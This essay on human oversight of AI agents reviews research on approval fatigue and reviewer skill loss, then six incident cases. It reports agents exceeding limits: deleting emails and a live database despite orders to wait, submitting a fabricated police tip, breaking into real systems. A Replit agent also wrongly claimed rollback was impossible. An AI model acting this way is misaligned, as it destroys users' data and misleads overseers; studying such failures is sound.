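Dhanorkar and colleagues don't treat approval of individual actions as a separate category. The developers talked most about reviewing results and rarely watched an agent work, which the researchers think was partly because the tasks were small and finished quickly. Developers who noticed trouble often did so because the agent was taking unusually long. One found that an agent that had gone off track couldn't be corrected, so it was better to stop it and start again.

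How closely the developers reviewed the agent's work depended on the job. One read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system, while another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype. Several relied on shortcuts that can fail. They assumed the agent had followed its plan, skimmed its explanations, or trusted it most on subjects they knew least. One had released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. Another felt safer when two agents gave similar answers, although two agents can make the same mistake.

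The reliance on plans affects how to interpret the 39% rejection rate. A user who argues with a plan is exercising real judgment, but the agent may then depart from the plan, as the comparison of coding agents' summaries with their logs showed. Approval of a plan, like the manager's $5,000 limit for invoices, is a decision about what should happen, and someone or something still has to check that the agent keeps to it.

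Reviewing the result is hard too. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they understood code less well when they hadn't written it, and one spent a long time working out how to change a font size. Each time the agent fixed something, developers felt they had to reread all the code in case it had changed something else. People now give agents longer tasks, which makes this worse. Nuro's Zhou describes starting an agent at 10 p.m. and finding three finished sets of changes after it stopped at 5 a.m.

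Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, found similar habits in 18 interviews and a survey of 115 practitioners. People were comfortable giving agents limited, low-risk access, but not letting them use sensitive data, take destructive actions or do anything outside the task. How closely people checked an agent also depended on how much they trusted it and how rushed they were.

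Salerno and colleagues therefore warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference. Some researchers are building systems that use a person's past decisions to learn when to ask again. If a clerk approves 50 payments on a busy afternoon because the queue is long, such a system could treat those approvals as a sign that the clerk no longer wants to see payments of that kind. Salerno and colleagues also want software to distinguish refusing one action from rejecting the whole approach. Without that distinction, a clerk who refuses a bank transfer may soon have to refuse the same payment by card.

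### A right answer from the wrong method

When an agent's method matters, checking only the result isn't enough. For *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory that was testing how well coding agents do ordinary research tasks. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group.

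The agent's answer fell within the permitted range, so it would have passed a check of the output. When the team examined its method, they found that it had used one fly to represent all of them, and that fly happened to move at close to the average speed. If three flies move at 4, 10 and 16 millimetres per second, for example, an agent that picks the middle one gets the right average of 10, but on the next recording it might pick the fastest.

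The lead researcher also described an error that could leave a graph looking plausible. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame, and the program will still run without errors.

The researcher checked selectively. When a fly walks, its left and right legs alternate, so on a graph of their positions one line should rise as the other falls. If the lines don't alternate, he can see that something has gone wrong without reading the agent's log. The check takes seconds, though it wouldn't catch the one-frame error. A similar check for the invoice clerk might be to compare the week's total with the total for the same week last year.

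Reading everything agents write is rarely practical. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Reading them would take about half an hour at 240 words a minute.

Passi and Singh argue that intervention depends on three other things: knowing what the system can and can't do, seeing what it is doing, and having real control over it. They say builders tend to add confirmation prompts because these are easier to make than a usable account of the agent's work. They want builders to let users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it, and employers to give reviewers time, training and the authority to stop an agent. Otherwise the reviewer becomes what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a failure they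 had little power to prevent.

The laboratory evaluated agents after their runs rather than approving actions one at a time, so the fieldwork provides little evidence about how often people approve bad actions. It does show that an expert can accept a correct number that came from an unacceptable method. A clerk could make the same mistake by approving a payment of the right amount when the agent had matched it to the wrong contract.

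### Whether overseeing agents wears people down

Mitchell and colleagues make a stronger claim, that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that using agents gradually weakens the attention, judgment and expertise people need to oversee them. Samir Passi co-authored this paper, the laboratory study and the interviews with 17 developers, so the agreement among the three is less independent than it might appear.

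The claim combines a short-term effect, approval fatigue, with a long-term one. Approval fatigue probably explains some of the decline among Anthropic's testers.

Over time, people who stop doing a task may lose the skill to judge it, and beginners may never acquire it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on skill loss in other kinds of automation, developers' accounts of losing touch with their code, and a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. This evidence makes the effect plausible, but writing an essay with a chatbot isn't the same as supervising an agent, and people's reports that they feel less engaged don't measure how many errors they miss. Mitchell and colleagues call for research on how skills decline in different workplaces.

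Their remedies address both effects. To keep people thinking, software could have reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's proposal, or state what assumption an approval depends on. For example, a clerk might have to enter the supplier's account number from the old contract before the new one appears. To save attention, a program could check routine details and group related actions for review. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate the work, and avoid appointing reviewers who benefit when the agent's output is approved.

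One proposal for preserving skill is to have people regularly do the task without AI. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) also proposes this, and compares it to requiring pilots to fly regularly without autopilot. It adds that oversight rules should require reviewers to demonstrate that they can override the system.

These measures have drawbacks. The agent saves the clerk no work during an hour spent paying invoices by hand, and a clerk asked about assumptions on every $40 bill would soon click through those questions too. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that people may dislike systems that make them rely less on AI. The extra effort therefore makes most sense where an error is expensive and the clerk has something to contribute, such as when approving a payment to a new account.

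They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines and autocomplete, and that designing around a temporary problem would be a mistake. They offer three replies. First, a search engine gives people documents to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan that may be changing as they read. Second, reports of mental decline are already appearing. Third, agents are improving too quickly for people to learn their faults before the faults change.

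The difference in the first reply is real, but it shows only that adapting will be harder. The second reply is weak because early users would report difficulties whether or not they later adapted. The third is more persuasive, though better agents also make fewer mistakes for people to catch. Whether people end up safer depends on how many harmful actions get through, which is the number the agent proposes multiplied by the share the reviewer misses. If an agent's harmful proposals fall from 10 in 1,000 to 4, and the clerk's catch rate falls from 60% to 20%, the number of harmful actions that get through still falls from 4 to 3.2 per 1,000.

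Anthropic's February figures give the objection some support, since experienced users had changed how they supervised the agent. They interrupted it more often, but that doesn't mean they caught more errors, and nobody measured whether they could still recognise a bad action.

A company with enough reviewers could test whether they catch fewer errors over time by planting errors when they start and again a year later. About 95 planted errors each time, spread across the staff, would give it roughly an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 60% to 40%. The company could also test whether practice prevents the decline by having some randomly chosen reviewers do the work without the agent one day a month.

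## Cases in which the person was missing, late or without effect

The six documented cases below show how failures unfold, which rates from experiments and usage records don't. For each case, the useful facts are what action was about to happen, whether anyone could see it waiting, who decided, when somebody noticed the error, and whether anyone could undo the action. Three cases involve AI agents. The other three involve doctors at an insurer and staff at a bank who used ordinary software, and are relevant because reporters and courts established in unusual detail what the approvers did.

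### Waits that existed only in words

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her main email inbox. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to", according to TechBriefly (2026). The agent had worked well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox, but it deleted more than 200 emails from her main one.

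In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), Yue described how humbling it was to tell her OpenClaw agent "Confirm before acting" and then watch it race through her inbox. She noticed immediately, but her messages ordering it to stop, which she posted as screenshots, had no effect (Krebs on Security, 2026). She couldn't stop the agent from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini hosting it.

Dataconomy reports that the larger inbox triggered a technical process that removed her instruction. This was probably compaction, in which an agent's software replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary so that the rest fits into the model's working memory. The model loses any instruction that the summary leaves out. This would also explain why the weeks of testing were misleading. A small inbox might never have filled the memory, so even a much longer test might not have revealed the fault.

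Yue's instruction to wait never created a pending state. Yan notes that a person who steps in after an agent has started may be too late, but Yue was quick enough to save whatever the agent hadn't yet deleted. Her order to stop, however, went to the same model that had already lost her order to wait. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the stop message was a pseudo-option. She had real control only at the computer itself, and she had to cross her home to reach it. A stop button on her phone that ended the program without going through the model would have made her an effective overseer, even without an approval step.

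The Replit case of July 2025 had a similar cause but a better ending. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a freeze, telling the agent to change nothing without his permission, but it ran commands that wiped the application's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and about as many companies. The software didn't hold the deletion for Lemkin's approval, so he never saw it proposed. The freeze was an instruction to the model, and the agent had direct access to the live data.

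Lemkin found out soon afterwards and asked whether he could get the data back. The agent told him that a rollback wouldn't work. He tried one anyway and it worked, but he would have missed the chance to reverse the deletion if he had believed the agent. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones. That remedy doesn't depend on Lemkin paying attention or the agent following instructions, because an agent that can reach only a development database can't delete the live one.

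In one of Anthropic's internal evaluations, the company told its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to fill in web forms but stop before the final submission. The model submitted forms several times because it expected another confirmation page, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Many websites do show such a page, but if an agent relies on the website for that pause and there isn't one, its click submits the form.

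### A false tip that nobody noticed for 72 days

Anthropic also had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, the model was on a Philadelphia police website that collects information about unsolved murders, where it filled in and sent the tip form. It began the tip with "I may have information regarding this case" and described a memory of seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, although the page had described no suspect. It left the optional name and contact fields blank.

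Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes the company as saying that these instructions "did not rule out form submissions". Nobody had told the model to wait, whereas Yue's agent had ignored an order to do so. Anthropic interprets the transcript as the model producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone, but says further analysis could change this view.

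The list of prohibitions illustrates a point that Mitchell and colleagues make about agents in general. People use agents because they don't have to specify every step, and for the same reason nobody can list every harmful sequence of steps in advance. A list of forbidden actions therefore allows anything its author didn't think of. A list of permitted actions stops anything unexpected, so it would have held the tip, along with many harmless clicks.

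According to the police, Anthropic told them that it discovered the submission on 28 September, and it notified them on 7 October. (*「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが"軽微な違反"をやりたい放題* (2026), on the Japanese site ITmedia, gives 8 October, after technical checks. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026) reports that the two sides met that day, which may explain the difference.) The police called the delay of two months unacceptable, but by their own dates it lasted 81 days, 72 until Anthropic noticed the submission and another nine until it told them. Detection took nearly nine tenths of that time. A rule that made companies report such incidents within a day of discovering them would have shortened the delay by about a week.

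The tip did little harm because of the police website, not anything Anthropic had set up. The site marked it as spam, and it never reached the unit that vets tips, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. Officials haven't explained why the filter caught it. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them, and then found it in the site's records. Both organisations had a record of the action for more than ten weeks before anyone at either noticed it.

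Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, groups the tip with other cases in which its models sent forms, ran commands on a server or worked around limits on access, and describes their real-world impact as minimal. The police accepted that Anthropic's safeguards had limited the effect, but objected to an AI system passing off invented information as a witness's knowledge. The two views are compatible. If the filter had let the tip through, detectives might have spent days looking for a person who didn't exist, and a log entry in September wouldn't have recovered that time.

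Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four more serious cases, in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. Nobody was waiting to approve the break-ins because nobody knew the targets were real.

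Anthropic found three of the four break-ins by searching about 141,000 transcripts with an AI agent, and published them on 30 July. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. The company came across these in August while collecting material for METR, an outside evaluation group. They contained the fourth break-in, which had been on record since January, about seven months earlier. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. The scan passed 9.2 million of them, or 1.9%, to Claude, which found the same four cases and no others as serious.

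After the false tip, Anthropic ended the test that had produced it and told the police it had added a validation step for future tests. It also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it has checked that its safeguards and monitoring work. A company whose agent is built to use the web can't cut off access, but for evaluations this is probably better than adding reviewers, because Anthropic runs each task hundreds or thousands of times to catch rare behaviour, and no one could read every click.

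### Approval in 1.2 seconds

At the health insurer Cigna, a doctor had to sign before the company refused certain claims. ProPublica reported in March 2023 that a program compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for it. When the two didn't match, the claim went to one of Cigna's doctors, who could reject a whole batch without opening any patient's file. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that rejecting 50 claims at a time took ten seconds. Over two months in 2022, the company's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

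That comes to about 100 hours of work, compared with 15,000 hours at three minutes per claim. The doctors added nothing to the decisions that the program hadn't already supplied, although each doctor was a gate by Baum and Laux's definition, since the claims waited for a qualified person to decide. The company's records would show a doctor's approval for every refusal.

Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. The company said the procedure speeds up payment for common, inexpensive tests, uses simple sorting software rather than AI, and denies nobody care because it happens after treatment. Denying a claim after treatment does not withhold care, but the patient may then have to pay the bill.

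A better defence is that the doctors may have had little to add. If a policy plainly doesn't cover a test for a given diagnosis, a doctor who reads the file for three minutes will reach the same answer as the program. Some of the refusals were surely like that, and the 1.2 seconds doesn't show how many of the others were wrong. But if the rule settles the matter, the signature protects nobody, and the honest description is an automated refusal with a right of appeal. ProPublica noted that under many states' laws, a doctor is expected to examine a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds, which gives a company a reason to keep the signature.

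Patients then had to find any error themselves. For one test that Cigna considered adding to the system, the company expected about 5% of patients to appeal. If patients with good and bad cases are equally likely to appeal, about 95% of the wrong refusals would stand even if every appeal were decided correctly. The true share might be lower, because patients with good cases may appeal more often, but so few appeals can't make up for the missing review.

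Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and let others go ahead. At that stage a judge decides only whether a claim is legally plausible, so the ruling didn't settle whether the doctors' approvals counted as review.

### Two mistakes at Citigroup

On 11 August 2020, three people handling a payment at Citibank all misread the same screen. The bank was administering a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon and meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest. To do this, staff had to enter the payment as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, and divert the principal to an internal account so that it never left the bank. Diverting it required three settings in the software, but a contractor filled in only one. A second contractor checked the entry, and a senior Citibank employee approved it. The bank sent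 out about $894 million, nearly all of it the bank's own money.

According to the trial court's 2021 ruling, all three people believed that the one setting was enough. A warning appeared that funds would leave the bank, but it gave no amount, and they were expecting the interest to go out. The warning was accurate but did not help them catch the mistake, because the same words would have fitted the correct payment.

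Adding approvers helps much less when they share a misunderstanding. If two reviewers each catch 60% of errors and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss 16%. If they misunderstand the software in the same way, the second reviewer catches nothing that the first one missed, and 40% get through. A third reviewer with the same training wouldn't change that. A display that showed the total leaving the bank next to the $7.8 million that was due might have helped them notice the error.

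The staff discovered the error the next day and asked for the money back. Some lenders returned it, but others kept about $500 million, arguing that Revlon owed it to them anyway. The trial court agreed with the lenders in February 2021. An appeals court overturned the ruling in September 2022, partly because the loan hadn't been due yet. Recovery took more than two years. Noticing the error quickly was necessary, but the outcome depended on whether the recipients would return the money.

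In April 2024, four years after the Revlon payment, Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280, the Financial Times reported in February 2025. The employee used a rarely needed backup screen whose amount field already contained 15 zeros, and didn't delete them. A second employee checked the entry and approved it. A third noticed a problem with the bank's balances 90 minutes after the credit appeared, and the bank reversed the credit some hours later, losing almost nothing.

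Citigroup said that its controls had identified the error promptly, and that other controls would have stopped the money from leaving the bank. The second claim is easy to believe, since $81 trillion is many times what the bank owns. The credit was also an entry between two of Citigroup's own ledgers, so the bank could reverse it without the agreement of anyone outside, unlike its payment to the Revlon lenders.

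This is the best example among the six of a later check catching an error that an approval had missed. The error was also unusually easy to catch. The amount was about 290 billion times too large, and although two people missed it on the entry screen, it was obvious to a third from the bank's balances. If the employee had typed $2,800 instead of $280, the balances would hardly have changed, and the third person would have had no reason to look further.

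### Which part failed

| Case | Could a person see the action waiting? | Who decided | When someone noticed | Could it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yue's emails, 2026 | No | The agent | Immediately | Yue halted it partway; recovery depends on whether the mail program kept the deleted messages |
| Replit database, 2025 | No | The agent | Soon afterwards | Yes, by a rollback the agent had called impossible |
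| False police tip, 2026 | No | The agent | After 72 days | Little to undo, because a spam filter had caught it |
| Cigna refusals, 2022 | Yes | A doctor, in batches | When a patient questioned the refusal | Only if the patient appealed |
| Revlon payment, 2020 | Yes | Three people | The next day | Partly at first, the rest after two years in court |
| $81 trillion credit, 2024 | Yes | Two people | After 90 minutes | Yes, within hours |

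In the three cases with agents, no person had a chance to refuse, while in the other three, people had the chance and approved. A missing approval step and an inattentive approver are separate faults, and a company that learned from only one group of cases would either add approval steps everywhere or conclude that they are worthless. Yue would almost certainly have refused a prompt to delete 200 emails, since she had just said that she wanted to decide. A fourth approver would probably have approved the Revlon payment, as the first three did.

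Building the missing gate isn't always simple either. Yan also wrote a program that sits between an agent and its tools, classifies each tool by whether it can spend, send, delete or read private data, and applies the user's rules. If no rule fits, or the program's confidence is low, the action waits for the user's decision. The list of prohibitions in Philadelphia lacked this safe default. On 100 tools new to the program, many of them chosen because they were ambiguous or high-stakes, its label for the main action matched the human labellers' 90% of the time, but its full list of actions matched theirs for only 69% of the tools.

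That approach suits a tool called "delete email" and would probably have stopped Yue's agent, but it suits a web browser much less well. Yan's program classifies tools by what they can do in general and doesn't inspect each call, so it would treat the click that sent the false tip the same as the click that opened the page. A gate for a browsing agent has to recognise when a click sends something to another party. Claude Haiku 4.5 got this wrong when it predicted one more confirmation page.

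The last column of the table has less to do with people than the others. A database backup, a spam filter and the fact that both ledgers belonged to the same bank limited the damage. Where nothing like this existed, as with the Revlon lenders, an alert employee could do little. Published failures, like the public reports of damaged files, are almost all actions that approval didn't stop, so these cases don't show that backups and filters matter more than reviewers in general.

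The same selection affects which failures people hear about. Yue's emails became news partly because her job is AI safety. Replit's agent failed while working for a customer who was posting every day. The police tip became public because Anthropic looked for it and told the police, who announced it before the company's own report came out. If an agent sent wrong information to an organization without a spam filter, and the company running the agent never searched its logs, the failure would not appear in any such list. This is a reason to think late detection is more common than one case in six.

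The cases also don't yield a single rate, because the result depends on which transcripts are counted. Anthropic's first search found three break-ins in about 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000. Its wider search found four in 481 million, or one in 120 million. That second rate becomes one in 2.3 million if only the 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access are counted. All three figures are correct, but none measures the chance that a person with an approval prompt would have stopped the model.

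A count of errors caught in time would be more useful, and banks already keep one. Citigroup reported the $81 trillion credit to its regulators as a near miss. According to an internal report that the Financial Times saw, the bank had ten near misses of $1 billion or more in 2024, down from 13 the year before. That count leaves out smaller errors and doesn't separate those an approver stopped from those someone found in the books afterwards.
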